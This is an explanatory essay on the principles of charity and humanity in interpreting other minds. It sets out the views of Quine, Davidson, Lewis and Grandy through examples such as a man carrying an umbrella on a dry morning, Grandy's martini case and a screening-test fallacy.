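# The principle of humanity and the principle of charity as starting assumptions for interpreting other minds

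## What must an interpreter assume before reading another mind?

The principle of charity and the principle of humanity are rules for interpreters. In this literature, an interpreter is anyone who assigns beliefs, desires and meanings to a person from what that person says and does. Charity, in its best-known forms, is the rule to prefer the interpretation on which the person is mostly right, or mostly rational. Humanity, which the philosopher Richard Grandy proposed in 1973, is the rule to prefer the interpretation on which the person's beliefs, desires and surroundings are related much as the interpreter's own are. Philosophers call beliefs, desires and similar states propositional attitudes, because each is an attitude towards a way the world might be. For example, a person can believe that it will rain, want it to rain, or dread that it will.

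Both rules answer the same difficulty. What people do, however closely anyone watches, is compatible with many different accounts of what they think.

### One act, many explanations

A man walks down a street on a dry morning carrying an umbrella. The obvious explanation is that he expects rain and wants to stay dry. But he would also carry it if he expected fierce sun and wanted shade, if he thought it belonged to a friend and wanted to return it, or if he was sure the day would stay dry and wanted something to lean on. In each case, it takes both a belief and a desire to explain why he is carrying the umbrella. If we attribute a different belief to him, we also have to attribute a different desire. Even a desire to get soaked would explain it if he also believed that umbrellas cause rain.

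The trade-off also holds for degrees of belief and desire. Suppose a man counts the nuisance of carrying an umbrella as 1 unit and the benefit of having it in the rain as 4. If he thinks the chance of rain is 50 per cent, the expected benefit is 2 units, so he takes it. A second man thinks the chance is only 10 per cent but hates getting wet so much that he counts the benefit as 20. His expected benefit is also 2. The two men carry their umbrellas on the same days, and both would leave them at home if the nuisance more than doubled.

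Offering people bets on rain can reveal how likely they think it is, but only if money is worth the same to them on a wet day as on a dry one. Someone who thinks rain is unlikely, but who would badly want the winnings for a taxi if it rained, may accept the same bets as someone who thinks rain is likely.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021), in *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, give the general form of the problem. Decision theory describes mathematically how choices depend on beliefs and desires. In Richard Jeffrey's version, a person's preferences fix only the product of how probable she thinks something is and how much she values it. Suppose Karla compares two possibilities in which she has a successful career, one where it snows in London in December 2020 and one where it snows in Copenhagen that month. She may well think one is likelier than the other, but two sets of probabilities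 that rank them in opposite orders can each reproduce all her preferences when paired with a matching set of values.

Stronger theories do yield a single set of probabilities, but they assume more about Karla's preferences. Leonard Savage's theory requires her to have preferences among acts that would produce the same consequence whatever happened. Suppose she allows some small chance that a meteorite will soon kill everyone. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson point out that even under a recent and much weaker form of Savage's requirement, there must then be an act that has the same result whether the meteorite kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Nobody can perform such an act, so an interpreter can't observe her choosing it.

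### Prior and likelihood

An interpreter weighs two probabilities, called the likelihood and the prior. The likelihood of an interpretation is how probable the observed behaviour would be if that interpretation were correct. Its prior is how probable the interpretation was before anyone observed the behaviour. Under Bayes's rule, the odds between two interpretations after an observation equal the ratio of their priors times the ratio of their likelihoods.

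Suppose an observer who knows the town and its weather starts out thinking the rain explanation is ten times as probable as the shade explanation. Suppose also that a man with either motive would carry an umbrella nine mornings in ten. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so seeing the umbrella leaves the odds at ten to one. If the man then opens it in full sunshine, the odds shift to eight to one in favour of shade, because a man who wanted shade would do that perhaps 80 per cent of the time and a man guarding against rain perhaps 1 per cent of the time.

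Observation can overturn a prior, but only where the interpretations predict different things. If two interpretations predict the same things equally strongly, as do "he half expects rain" and "he merely loathes rain", their relative probability stays where the prior put it, however long the interpreter watches.

David Lewis's theory of belief and desire has a similar structure, as *Radical Misinterpretation* (Elliott, 2023) reconstructs it. One group of principles requires an interpretation to fit the causes and effects of a person's mental states. Lewis expected many very different interpretations to meet this requirement, so a second group sets presumptions about what people are apt to believe and want, mainly to break ties. For example, these presumptions count against attributing to someone a basic craving for a saucer of mud, even though such a craving, combined with strange enough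 beliefs, could fit a great deal of ordinary behaviour. Strong evidence could still override them.

Lewis thought these presumptions belonged to the everyday theory that gives the words "belief" and "desire" their meaning. They are not quite priors, since a prior measures an interpreter's confidence, but they serve the same purpose. He called them principles of charity in some places and principles of humanity in others, which shows how loosely the labels are used.

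### Charity, from one name to a whole language

Jackman traces the original formulation of charity to N. L. Wilson, who offered it in 1959 as a rule about names. Wilson imagined a man, Charles, who makes five statements about someone he calls "Caesar": that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon, was murdered on the Ides of March, was addicted to the ablative absolute (a Latin construction), and was married to Boudica. Julius Caesar fits the first four, but another man was Boudica's husband. Wilson's rule is to pick the individual who makes the most of Charles's statements true, so the name refers to Julius Caesar and Charles is mistaken about the marriage. In a doctoral thesis, Siantonas (2023) notes that the example takes a lot for granted, since the listener already understands every other word Charles uses.

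In 1960, W. V. Quine described a linguist who must translate an unknown language without the help of a dictionary, a bilingual guide or a related language. She can observe what prompts speakers to assent to a sentence or dissent from it. If adding a certain word to sentences reliably turns assent into dissent and vice versa, she translates the word as "not".

Suppose a linguist's draft translation has the speakers affirming contradictions. Quine's maxim is that when assertions look startlingly false, the cause is probably a hidden difference of language. Past a certain point, silliness in the speaker is less likely than a bad translation. Siantonas compares this to David Hume's argument about miracles, which asks whether it is more probable that the miracle happened or that the witness is wrong. The linguist must likewise decide whether a whole community blunders in elementary logic or she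 has made a mistake in a very hard task, and she should accept the less improbable explanation. People make the same kind of judgement about prior probabilities in their own language. When an English speaker answers a question with "yes and no", listeners assume that he is taking the question in two senses, not that he believes a contradiction.

Donald Davidson, Quine's most influential successor on this subject, gave charity a larger role. He asked how anyone could interpret a speaker while knowing neither the speaker's language nor the speaker's beliefs. The problem is circular, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson*, because an interpreter cannot tell what the sentences mean without knowing what the speaker believes, and cannot identify the beliefs without knowing what the sentences mean. This is the umbrella problem with meaning in place of desire. If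 a man says "Es regnet," the belief an interpreter should attribute to him depends on whether the words mean that it is raining or that the sun is out.

Davidson starts with the sentences a speaker holds true, which an interpreter can hope to identify before she knows what they mean. She notices that a man called Kurt holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining near him and not otherwise. Assuming that he is generally right about the weather around him, she provisionally concludes that the sentence is true when it is raining. She tests this conclusion against further sentences, revising the meanings and beliefs she attributes together. She may well conclude that some speakers are mistaken. In Siantonas's example, someone far from a window sees condensation running down it on a cloudy day and says "Es regnet", but Kurt, standing at the window, objects. Because the interpreter already has a working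 account of the sentence, she can say that the first speaker is wrong about the weather.

Davidson also argued that no interpreter could do without charity, because people can be wrong about a particular thing only if they have a background of true beliefs. Someone who says that there is milk in the fridge may be wrong about the milk. But if she had no true beliefs about fridges, such as what they are for or where in the house this one stands, there would be little reason to think that she was talking about a fridge.

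### Truth, rationality and likeness

Philosophers have recommended at least three policies under the name of charity: interpreting a person as right as often as possible, as rational as possible, and as much like the interpreter as possible. Lewis (1974) covers all three in a few lines of *Radical Interpretation*. He says an interpreter should represent a man called Karl as believing what Karl ought to believe, which in our opinion is what we believe ourselves, or perhaps what we would have believed in his place.

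The principles of charity and humanity can lead to different interpretations of a man who carries an umbrella on a day that stays dry. An interpreter who follows charity tries to make his beliefs true, so she will credit him with believing that it would stay dry and must then find another motive for the umbrella, such as shade. If she follows humanity, she tries to make him rational and will ask what evidence he had. If the morning forecast predicted rain, he had good reason to expect it, and she should ascribe that belief to him even though it was false.

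Now suppose that the forecast promised a dry day, but that he got drenched the day before. One drenching is poor evidence against a forecast, so an interpreter who assumes he is rational has reason to return to the explanation that he carries the umbrella for shade. But if she knows that after a soaking she carries an umbrella herself for a week whatever the forecast, she can assume he is like her and attribute the same small irrationality to him.

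Wilson's rule clearly concerns truth rather than rationality. Siantonas imagines that Charles memorized eight sentences about Caesar as a boy, half of them false, and has luckily forgotten most of the false ones. His beliefs would then be true largely by accident, but the rule would apply to him in the same way. Quine is closer to rationality, since he worried more about absurdity than about plain error. Lewis required rationality both in his principle of charity and in a separate Rationalization Principle, under which Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, he must have attitudes that made raising it a good idea. This second requirement is weak by itself, because it is met even by a man who carries an umbrella because he wants to get soaked and thinks umbrellas bring on rain. Ruling him out requires a further standard for the beliefs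 and desires themselves.

The principles of charity and humanity are easy to confuse because they mostly recommend the same interpretation when two sensible people share the same surroundings. More fundamentally, an interpreter who tries to maximise truth has only her own view of it to go by, so she maximises agreement with herself. Lewis raised this objection to his own principle and dismissed it, asking whether we should instead go by an opinion we do not hold. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson take the consequence more seriously. Three charitable people with different values, beliefs and evidence will undoubtedly interpret Karla in three different ways. The interpreter's own outlook therefore affects the result even when the official standard is truth, whereas Grandy's principle of humanity makes resemblance to the interpreter the standard itself.

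### Finding out and making it so

Charity and humanity can also answer two different questions: how to find out what somebody thinks, and what makes it the case that he thinks it. Lewis was explicit that he was asking only the second. He imagined a knower who has every physical fact about Karl, down to the charges of his particles and the light that reaches his eyes, and who must derive from these what Karl believes, wants and means. Lewis called this figure a way of dramatising the problem of how the physical facts determine the mental ones. Wilson wrote of investigating who "Caesar" is, but he wanted to know how words come to attach to things. According to Siantonas, Quine and Grandy were mainly concerned with finding out what people think, and Davidson with both questions.

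Some philosophers hold that whatever an interpreter must assume about a mind must also be true of it. Byrne's *Interpretivism* is named after a thesis he finds in Davidson and Daniel Dennett. The thesis is that what a person believes can never differ from what an ideally placed interpreter would judge her to believe, and that we can know this without investigation. Colin McGinn disagreed. He argued that an interpreter has to assume that people generally trust their own experience, but concluded that a being that systematically distrusts its experience could exist, even though nobody could interpret it.

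When two interpretations tie, the significance of the tie depends on whether we are asking how to find out what someone thinks or what makes it true that they think it. If we are trying to find out, the tie reflects our ignorance. The man with the umbrella has some definite expectation of rain, but the observer cannot discover it. If we are asking what makes it true, a tie that survives all the physical facts and all the correct principles suggests that there is nothing more to know. Davidson was fairly relaxed about this and likened rival interpretations to temperatures in Fahrenheit and Celsius. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are less relaxed, because they think Karla may really consider snow and success more likely with one city than with the other, and they count any method that leaves the point open as a failure. Lewis thought that if such a tie remains when nothing in the person's own mind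 is unsettled, we have not yet found all the principles.

The two questions also call for different support. A rule for finding out what someone believes is worth using if it is accurate often enough, even if it fails badly with some people. A principle about what makes it true that someone has a belief must hold for everyone who has beliefs. On Elliott's reading, this is one reason Lewis required only that believers be near enough to rational, with plenty of room for error. A stricter requirement would have implied that ordinary people have no beliefs.

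## What does the principle of humanity say, and what did Grandy want it for?

In *Reference, meaning, and belief*, Grandy (1973) set out to refine Quine's account of translation. He started from the premise that people want a translation so that they can predict and explain what the speaker does. He then added that people make such predictions by using themselves as the model, and this led him to the principle of humanity.

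### From translation to prediction

Suppose a visitor hears a farmer shout two sentences in a language she is learning. She translates them as "The river is rising" and "The sheep are on the bank", and takes him to believe both. She assumes that he wants to keep his sheep, so she predicts that he will run to the bank. To make this prediction, she needs what Grandy called "some model of the agent", a way of working out what someone with those beliefs and desires will do.

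Decision theory could serve as the model. The visitor would list everything the farmer might do, work out how probable he thinks each outcome is and how much he values it, and predict the act with the highest expected value. Gibson (2010) reports in a doctoral thesis, *Freud, Modularity, and the Principle of Charity*, that Grandy allowed this might work for someone who had elicited all of an agent's beliefs and desires, but set it aside because "this is not what we do in practice". The visitor makes her prediction without knowing everything the farmer believes and wants.

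Gibson notes that Grandy gave little argument beyond this remark, which shows that people must use something other than decision theory, but not that what they use is better. An interpreter who could find out all the farmer's attitudes and compute with them would have less reason to follow Grandy. Gibson also sees the influence of Dennett, who had published *Intentional Systems* two years earlier and also stressed prediction. But Dennett predicted actions from beliefs and desires by assuming that the agent is rational, while Grandy did it by considering what the interpreter would do with the same beliefs and desires.

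On Grandy's account, the visitor asks what she would do if she thought the river was rising and wanted to save some sheep on the bank. Later writers call this simulation. She doesn't have to share the farmer's beliefs, and may see that the water is actually falling. She needs to know only a few of his relevant attitudes, provided that his beliefs and desires lead him to act roughly as hers would lead her.

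Grandy wrote that a translation is useless for our purposes if it connects someone's beliefs and desires in a way "too bizarre for us to make sense of." Siantonas illustrates this with a bridegroom. On one translation, he would like to dance with his bride but expects to look clumsy. An interpreter who imagines being in his position will expect him to dance, because the pressure to dance at his own wedding is so strong. On another translation, he wants to dance with an abacus and believes that this will halve the number of shots that Leeds United, a football club, have on goal. The interpreter can't even tell whether he wants Leeds to win, so she can't predict what he will do next.

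Grandy therefore proposed a "pragmatic constraint" on translation, which he called the principle of humanity. It requires that the "imputed pattern of relations among beliefs, desires, and the world" resemble our own as closely as possible. A translation that meets this condition lets the interpreter make predictions, though they may still be wrong. If the farmer sits down and lights his pipe, the visitor should look for another translation that makes sense of his sitting down, perhaps that the river was falling.

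### A likeness in the pattern

Grandy asked interpreters to assume that another person's attitudes connect with one another and with the world much as their own do. The attitudes themselves can be very different from the interpreter's. For example, an eighteenth-century doctor believes that bleeding a patient brings down a fever, wants his patient to recover, and reaches for a lancet. A modern interpreter thinks his belief is false and his treatment dangerous. But he got the belief from teachers and books, as she got her own medical beliefs, and he acts on it to help his patient, as she would act on hers. She could instead credit him with modern medical opinions and a secret wish to weaken his patients. He would then agree with her about medicine, but she couldn't explain how he got those opinions, so under the principle of humanity this is the worse interpretation.

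People often summarise the principle as an instruction to attribute to others the attitudes one would have in their circumstances. That wording comes from Dennett, who used it in 1987 for a family of rules he called projective principles. It is easy to misapply. A woman who hates olives sees a friend looking at a bowl of them, asks herself what she would want in his place, and decides that he wants the bowl taken away. Grandy's formulation doesn't support that conclusion, because her friend's taste for olives can lead him to reach for the bowl just as her taste for cheese leads her to reach for the cheese. The two wordings agree only if a person's "circumstances" include his tastes, his history and his other beliefs.

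The philosopher Hans-Johann Glock objects that if interpreters must know a person's position before they can say what he believes, and his position includes what he believes and wants, they can never begin. Gibson replies that Grandy's condition applies to whole interpretations, which an interpreter can draw up and compare without first settling any of the person's beliefs. In the doctor's case, the interpreter compares two complete accounts of his mind with what she can find out about his training and behaviour, and asks which account connects these things more as her own mind would.

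Gibson finds a different difficulty more troubling. To judge the likeness, an interpreter must know how her own beliefs and desires are related, and to know that she must attribute beliefs and desires to herself. In a theory of what it is to have a belief, this would lead to a regress, since every attribution would rest on an earlier one. Grandy didn't need to worry about this because he was explaining translation, and could assume that translators know their own minds.

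### Obviousness depends on where the speaker stands

Grandy read Quine as advising translators to maximise agreement with speakers about obvious truths. He thought this was correct but not general enough, because obviousness comes in degrees and varies with the speaker's situation. He proposed instead that "the importance of agreement is proportional to obviousness". He took a speaker's situation to include focus of attention, expectations, instruments and past history. Grandy suggested that Quine may have left these out because they are hard to define in terms of observable behaviour, which was the only evidence Quine allowed his linguist.

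Suppose a linguist on a ship has provisionally translated a sentence as "There is no other ship in sight", and three people assent to it while a ship lies on the horizon. One is a lookout with a telescope pointed at it. If the translation is right, he has missed something he could hardly miss, so his assent is strong evidence against the translation. The second is a passenger looking at the same spot without a telescope, and her assent is weaker evidence. The third is reading a novel, so his assent is hardly any evidence at all.

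The principle of humanity explains why the linguist should weigh the three cases differently. She would have seen the ship herself if she had been holding a telescope, but might well have missed it if she had been holding a novel. According to Gibson, Grandy plainly held that Quine's advice, once corrected for degree and situation, follows from the principle of humanity.

### The man with a martini

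Grandy's best-known argument is a case in which an interpreter misunderstands a speaker by trying to make his words true. Paul arrives at a party, looks at a man drinking a martini, and says "The man with a martini is a philosopher". The man in front of him is not a philosopher, but a philosopher is drinking a martini in the garden, where Paul can't see him.

Paul is surely talking about the man in front of him, even though an interpreter who wants to make what he says true should take him to mean the man in the garden. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity asks how Paul could have come to hold each belief. Paul can see the man in front of him, and people often form false beliefs about those they see. As Siantonas suggests, he may have noticed a resemblance to someone else or misread a visual cue. But Paul doesn't know that the man in the garden exists, so nothing would explain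 his having a belief about that man. In Grandy's words, it is better to attribute "an explicable falsehood than a mysterious truth".

Gibson retells the story with names. Ron, a stamp collector, is standing near Paul. Paul mishears someone describing Ron as a philatelist and says "John is a philosopher". A philosopher called John happens to be in the garden. Both the name and the description fit John rather than Ron, yet it is still natural to say that Paul has a false belief about Ron, because the mishearing fully explains what he said.

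The case is a stronger objection to some versions of charity than to others. An interpreter who applied Wilson's rule to Paul's statement alone would choose the man in the garden, because only he makes it true. Grandy aimed the case at Quine. Siantonas thinks this was a mistake, and an odd one, since Grandy had just been discussing the importance Quine gave to the obvious. Gibson also denies that Quine wanted translators to maximise truth. Both seem to be right. Nothing about a man in the garden is obvious to someone indoors, and nobody can tell at a glance that a man isn't a philosopher, so a rule about obvious truths gives no reason to prefer the man in the garden. Davidson's version of charity also allowed for intelligible errors.

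### The causal theory of belief

Grandy thought we would refuse to credit Paul with a belief about the philosopher in the garden because we hold a causal theory of belief. He didn't state the theory precisely, but Gibson reconstructs it as the claim that the physical things people have beliefs about are generally things they have interacted with, directly or through intermediaries. For example, someone can interact with a man by seeing him or by hearing about him from a friend who met him.

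Grandy acknowledged a debt to the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who had proposed a causal theory of knowledge in 1967. In Gibson's view, Grandy took Goldman's restriction on what people can know and applied it to what they can believe. Siantonas describes how Grandy then derived causal theories of knowledge and reference from this restriction on belief. Knowledge requires belief, so if we can have beliefs only about things we have some causal connection to, we can have knowledge only about those things. And because a good translation should not credit speakers with beliefs they could not have formed, it should not take their words to refer to things they have no causal connection to.

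But the causal theory can't fully explain the martini case. Suppose Paul once read a book by the man in the garden. He now has an indirect causal connection to the man, and may believe that the man writes well or is wrong about Kant. When Paul says "The man with a martini is a philosopher", he still isn't talking about the author, because he has no reason to think that the author is at the party, let alone holding a martini. Interpreting him as talking about the author fails because an interpreter must be able to explain how Paul came to believe what she says he believes. A missing causal connection is one reason she might be unable to explain this.

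Grandy also goes beyond his original argument when he moves to a theory of reference. He had argued that a translation which makes someone's mind too strange is useless for prediction, but a useless translation might still be correct, as the true account of McGinn's uninterpretable being would be. Grandy was aware of this gap. Siantonas quotes him as saying that how far an account of the evidence for a translation also explains what makes it correct depends on "one's view of the connection between evidence and truth". Readers who think the evidence can favor an incorrect translation can accept the principle of humanity as advice to translators without accepting that it determines what anybody's words refer to.

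### How alike, and in what respects?

Gibson complains that Grandy's formulation is vague, because Grandy never specified which relations among beliefs, desires and the world have to match. How much the principle rules out depends on how finely the interpreter describes those relations. "People do what they think will get them what they want" is true of nearly everyone, even a man who carries an umbrella because he hopes to get soaked, so it rules out very little. But the interpreter could also describe her own pattern in such detail, down to which forecasters she trusts and how dark a cloud must be before she goes back for her coat, that almost no one else would match it. The principle is useful only at a level of detail somewhere between these extremes.

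Goldman later suggested where to draw the line, in *Interpretation Psychologized* (1989). He thought an interpreter tends to assume that other people share her basic ways of forming beliefs and her fundamental categories, or at least her ways of forming categories. She can still allow for differences in the evidence they have met and the habits of inference they have learned. He called the shared ways of forming beliefs "processes" and the learned habits "methods", and pointed out that differences in evidence and method can produce very different sets of beliefs. The eighteenth-century doctor, for example, remembers, generalises and trusts his teachers much as a modern doctor does, but they taught him a different theory of fever.

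The shared categories help to rule out interpretations that fit a person's words and surroundings equally well but attribute peculiar concepts. When someone with no scientific education points at a table and names it, an interpreter could credit him with a belief about a table or about a mass of molecules. Lewis had hoped to settle such choices by favouring the categories that are most natural in themselves, regardless of the thinker. Goldman objected that a mass of molecules is arguably a more natural kind than a table, yet we should take the man to be thinking about the table. He thought interpreters should instead favour the categories that come naturally to human beings.

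Under Goldman's distinction, remembering is plainly a basic process and long division is plainly a learned method, but believing what one reads in print could be either. Even with an agreed list of relations, an interpreter would need some way to weigh one departure against another. A woman might tell everyone that she loves her job but apply for a new one every week. If she means what she says, her actions don't fit her feelings in the usual way, and if she is lying out of politeness, her words don't fit what she thinks. Grandy asked for the closest possible resemblance to our own pattern, but gave no method for deciding which of these interpretations is closer.

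It is also unclear whose pattern "our own" refers to. If it means the individual interpreter's, a woman who never believes rumours will be slow to see that her neighbour's opinions come from gossip. If it means that of people in general, she will interpret her neighbour better, but only by drawing on what she knows about people. Grandy's argument depended on an interpreter being able to use herself as the model, and this woman is a poor model for her neighbour.

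Another open question is whether the pattern includes the mistakes people characteristically make. Grandy wrote that epistemological principles, which concern how beliefs ought to answer to evidence, play a large role in determining what an interpreter can reasonably attribute to a speaker. Gibson observes that the causal theory of belief looks like such a principle. If all the relevant relations were like that, the principle of humanity would be close to a version of charity that requires people to be rational. But nothing Grandy wrote commits him to this, and Gibson follows the philosopher Edward Stein in taking the principle to allow for patterns of reasoning that break the rules. Siantonas also takes it to mean that if we would believe something unreasonable in another person's place, we should attribute that belief to them.

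The martini case doesn't help us choose between these readings, because Paul may have had good grounds for his mistake. A better test is a man at a roulette table who sees red come up six times in a row, bets on black and says that black is due. On one interpretation, he thinks the earlier spins have made black more likely, which is a fallacy. On another, he knows that earlier spins don't affect the next one, and says black is due only because gamblers talk like that. An interpreter who assumes that people reason well should prefer the second interpretation, while one who has been tempted by the fallacy herself, and counts such lapses as part of how people think, should prefer the first.

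Grandy's purpose is a reason to count them. Someone trying to predict the man's bet after six blacks in a row will do better if she knows that he reasons badly about runs. Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett later argued similarly about charity itself, holding that strong versions, which discourage interpreters from ever judging people irrational, are likely to block the understanding of human behaviour. They defended a moderate version that permits such judgements where there is empirical evidence for them. That evidence is harder to get for an interpreter who relies on her own case. If she commits the gambler's fallacy without realising it, she will predict the man's bets quite well but think that he is reasoning correctly.

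## Is humanity a real rival to the charity of Davidson and Lewis?

Grandy offered the principle of humanity as an improvement on Quine's principle of charity. Davidson and Lewis were working out their own versions of charity at about the same time, and both allowed interpreters to conclude that people are wrong. If Davidson would also say that Paul has a false belief about the man in front of him, Grandy's martini case is no reason to prefer humanity to Davidson's charity. Fitzgerald (2008) defends Davidson in this way in *Charity and Humanity in the Philosophy of Language*. He thinks Grandy's criticisms of Quine are sound, which Gibson and Siantonas doubt, but argues that those criticisms don't apply to the principle Davidson developed from Quine's.

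### Davidson's allowances for error

Davidson said his general policy of making speakers right needed many obvious modifications, and Gibson collects several of them. In 1973 Davidson wrote that interpreters should accept "intelligible error" and weigh how likely various kinds of mistake are. Over the next two years he added that interpreters can tolerate more disagreement about theory than about what is evident, and more about how things are than about how they look. They can also consider anything about an individual that might explain an odd answer.

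Suppose a linguist's draft translation has a fisherman saying that the moon is about as big as his island. She can keep it, because he has no way to measure the moon and this is a natural guess. But if the draft has him saying that the full moon looks square, she should revise it.

These allowances resemble Grandy's rule that agreement matters more the more obvious the point is. Gibson quotes Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, two leading commentators on Davidson, who think Davidson's way of applying charity is much closer to the principle of humanity than his critics have supposed. Davidson said less than Grandy about how obviousness varies with a speaker's situation, but his remark about individual differences seems to assume that it does. Gibson suggests that Davidson had learned from Grandy, but this is uncertain because Davidson's remark about intelligible error appeared in the same year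 as Grandy's paper.

Davidson took longer to give up agreement as the aim. In 1975 he still saw general agreement between interpreter and speaker as a point in favour of a method of interpretation. By 1984 he sided with Lewis and wrote that charity should make a speaker as intelligible as possible, which is different from giving her the interpreter's beliefs.

This change also protected his theory from a regress. If a theory of what it is to have a belief uses likeness to the interpreter as its standard, someone must first establish what the interpreter believes. Gibson argues that this regress threatens Davidson only if charity involves comparing the speaker's beliefs with the interpreter's. Judging whether the speaker's beliefs fit her evidence doesn't require establishing the interpreter's beliefs first.

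### The flat earth and the brain in a vat

Davidson never entirely gave up truth as a standard for interpretation. In the same 1975 essay in which he ranked kinds of disagreement, he doubted that anyone had ever believed the earth is flat, because someone so wrong about the earth might not be thinking about it at all. Siantonas objects that this ignores the evidence people had. Until travellers could report that different stars are visible from distant places, it was reasonable to believe the earth was flat, and Aristotle named and argued against three philosophers who did. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity would agree with Siantonas, since she can imagine believing the same thing if she had never heard of the evidence against it.

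McGinn made a related objection to Davidson in 1986, using the case of a brain in a vat. A machine supplies all the brain's experiences and turns some of its activity into speech. Whenever the brain says "There is a round red thing before me", no such thing is there, but an electrode is sending a certain voltage into its occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. Davidson's interpreter matches sentences to the conditions in which a speaker holds them true. McGinn thought the interpreter would therefore have to take the sentence to mean that the electrode is sending that voltage, which would make what the brain says true.

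Davidson had a reason to accept this result. He held that the causes of a belief help determine what it is about. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he concluded that anyone who can be interpreted must have largely true beliefs, so we cannot be wrong about nearly everything. McGinn didn't believe that scepticism could be answered so easily. He compared the brain in the vat with a twin that has a normal body and whose neurons fire exactly the same way. If the twin is thinking about something round and red, it is hard to accept that the brain in the vat is thinking about voltages. McGinn allowed that a thinker's surroundings make some difference to what she thinks, but not this much.

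His own method starts from experience. The interpreter studies the brain's perceptual system to find out what experiences the brain is having, and assumes that the brain generally trusts them. She then attributes to it the false belief that there is a round red thing in front of it.

It is less clear what Grandy's interpreter should conclude. She wants the brain's beliefs to be related to the world and to one another as her own are, but no interpretation fully achieves this. If the brain believes there is a red thing in front of it, the belief follows from its experience in the usual way, but no red thing helped cause the belief. If it believes there is an electrode, the belief has a suitable cause but is unrelated to how things look to the brain. The first interpretation seems more human, because people dreaming or hallucinating often believe in things that aren't there, whereas nobody comes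 to believe in a voltage by seeming to see something red.

### A mistake that most people make

Davidson wrote that interpreters should use everything we know about how evidence supports belief to decide where to allow for error. Gibson takes this to mean that only normative relations matter to Davidson, such as whether someone's evidence justifies her belief. Grandy's principle can also cover common fallacies, such as the roulette player's.

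Imagine a screening test for a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The test detects every case, but also gives a positive result for 5 per cent of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, about 51 will test positive and only one of them will be ill, so someone who tests positive has about a 2 per cent chance of being ill. Suppose that most people who hear these figures overlook how rare the disease is and put the chance at about 95 per cent.

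Ana has just tested positive, and a nurse explains the figures to her. Ana says in her own language that she is "tavi" ill. A linguist who has heard the word only a few times can't yet tell whether it means "possibly" or "almost certainly". If the linguist wants Ana's belief to be justified, she should choose "possibly", because that is the correct conclusion from the figures. If she follows the principle of humanity, she should choose "almost certainly", because she would expect most people to conclude that, including herself if she hadn't worked through the numbers.

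Davidson could reply that his interpreter should consider how likely various mistakes are, and this one is very likely. If she knows how people usually handle such figures, she too can choose "almost certainly". But she would still count the mistake against that translation, though less heavily than a rarer mistake. Grandy's interpreter has no reason to count it against the translation at all. If Ana has never studied probability, a correct answer would be more surprising than this mistake.

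Davidson's reply also depends on where the interpreter learned about people's habits. Psychologists learn how people reason about such tests by asking questions and understanding the answers, so they must already have interpreted many people. A linguist who has read their work can use it to interpret Ana. But Davidson wanted to explain how anyone could interpret a speaker from scratch, and Gibson points out that such an explanation would be circular if it relied on these findings.

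Gibson sees one way a theory like Davidson's could still adopt the principle of humanity. The concepts of belief and desire might themselves imply that these states are related in ways that norms of reasoning don't require, and an interpreter could then know this without any research. But there is little sign that Davidson held this view, and it would be unlikely to help with Ana, because people can understand what a belief is without knowing that anyone makes mistakes about screening tests.

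In his main argument, Gibson uses a deeper kind of irrationality to challenge Davidson's view that a creature must be largely rational to have beliefs and desires at all. His counterexample is Freud's id, a part of the mind that seeks to satisfy wishes by imagining that they have come true. Gibson argues that if science could discover such a thing, we can't know in advance that everything with beliefs and desires must be rational. He doesn't claim that Freud was right. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity could accept that people have ids if she has one too, but she would be unlikely to discover them by asking herself what she would do in someone else's place.

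### "Would have made, or should have made"

Lewis's version of charity is harder to separate from the principle of humanity. In 1974 Lewis wrote that we should even attribute to Karl the errors that we "would have made, or should have made" with his evidence and training. Often these are the same errors. With the evidence Aristotle's predecessors had, we would have believed, reasonably, that the earth is flat. But the two can differ, since most of us would have made Ana's mistake even though none of us should have.

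Lewis then suggested a more exact version of charity. There must be a single method of learning from experience that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly the beliefs we attribute to him. There must also be a single set of basic values that would lead from our beliefs to roughly our desires, and from Karl's beliefs to roughly his desires.

Suppose we grew up among vipers and Karl grew up where all the snakes were harmless. If we and Karl all expect new snakes to be like the ones we have met, we will think snakes are dangerous and he will think they are safe. If none of us wants to be hurt, we will want to run from a snake and he won't. Karl's beliefs and desires differ from ours, but they are connected in the same way, as Grandy's principle requires. Lewis asked only for a rough match because upbringing can also affect how people learn and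 what they value. Karl may never have learned to beware of hasty generalisation, or he may have learned to like raw eel.

Charity was one of six constraints in Lewis's paper. Another was the Rationalization Principle, and the other four concerned language:

- **Truthfulness:** Karl and the people he talks to try to speak truly in his language, and expect this of one another.
- **Generativity:** The meanings of his sentences follow from a finite set of rules, preferably simple ones.
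- **Manifestation:** The things he is disposed to say normally express what he believes, unless he has some reason for deception or secrecy.
- **Triangle:** His beliefs and desires are the same whether we express them in his language or in ours.

Lewis preferred to work out Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and history before working out what his words mean. He thought Davidson's method, which starts from the sentences a speaker holds true, relied too heavily on speech. Before deciding how to translate "tavi", a linguist who followed Lewis would want to know whether Ana had made her will.

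### Near enough to rational

Elliott sets out the more mathematical form that the constraints on beliefs and desires take in Lewis's later work. Let P be the probabilities a person starts with, and U the values he places on the ways the world might be. Receiving evidence e changes his probabilities from P to P(·|e). An interpretation fits him if, whatever evidence he received, he would choose an act with the highest expected value according to P(·|e) and U. Many pairs of P and U can fit the same person, so Lewis used his presumptions about what people are apt to believe and want to choose among them.

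One of these presumptions concerns strange categories. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green if first examined before a certain date, and blue otherwise. Suppose that Karl has examined a thousand emeralds before that date and found them all green. He should expect this whether all emeralds are green or all emeralds are grue. If he initially thought these two hypotheses equally likely, and considered no others, he should still think so, and should give even odds that the first emerald he examines after the date will be blue. This conclusion doesn't violate the rules of probability, but Lewis thought that our everyday understanding of people includes a presumption against interpreting anyone in this way.

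Lewis described all these presumptions as constraints of rationality, but admitted that he was using "rationality" unusually broadly. Elliott calls them principles of humanity, partly to distinguish them from the 1974 version of charity, which also covered how people revise their beliefs when they get new evidence.

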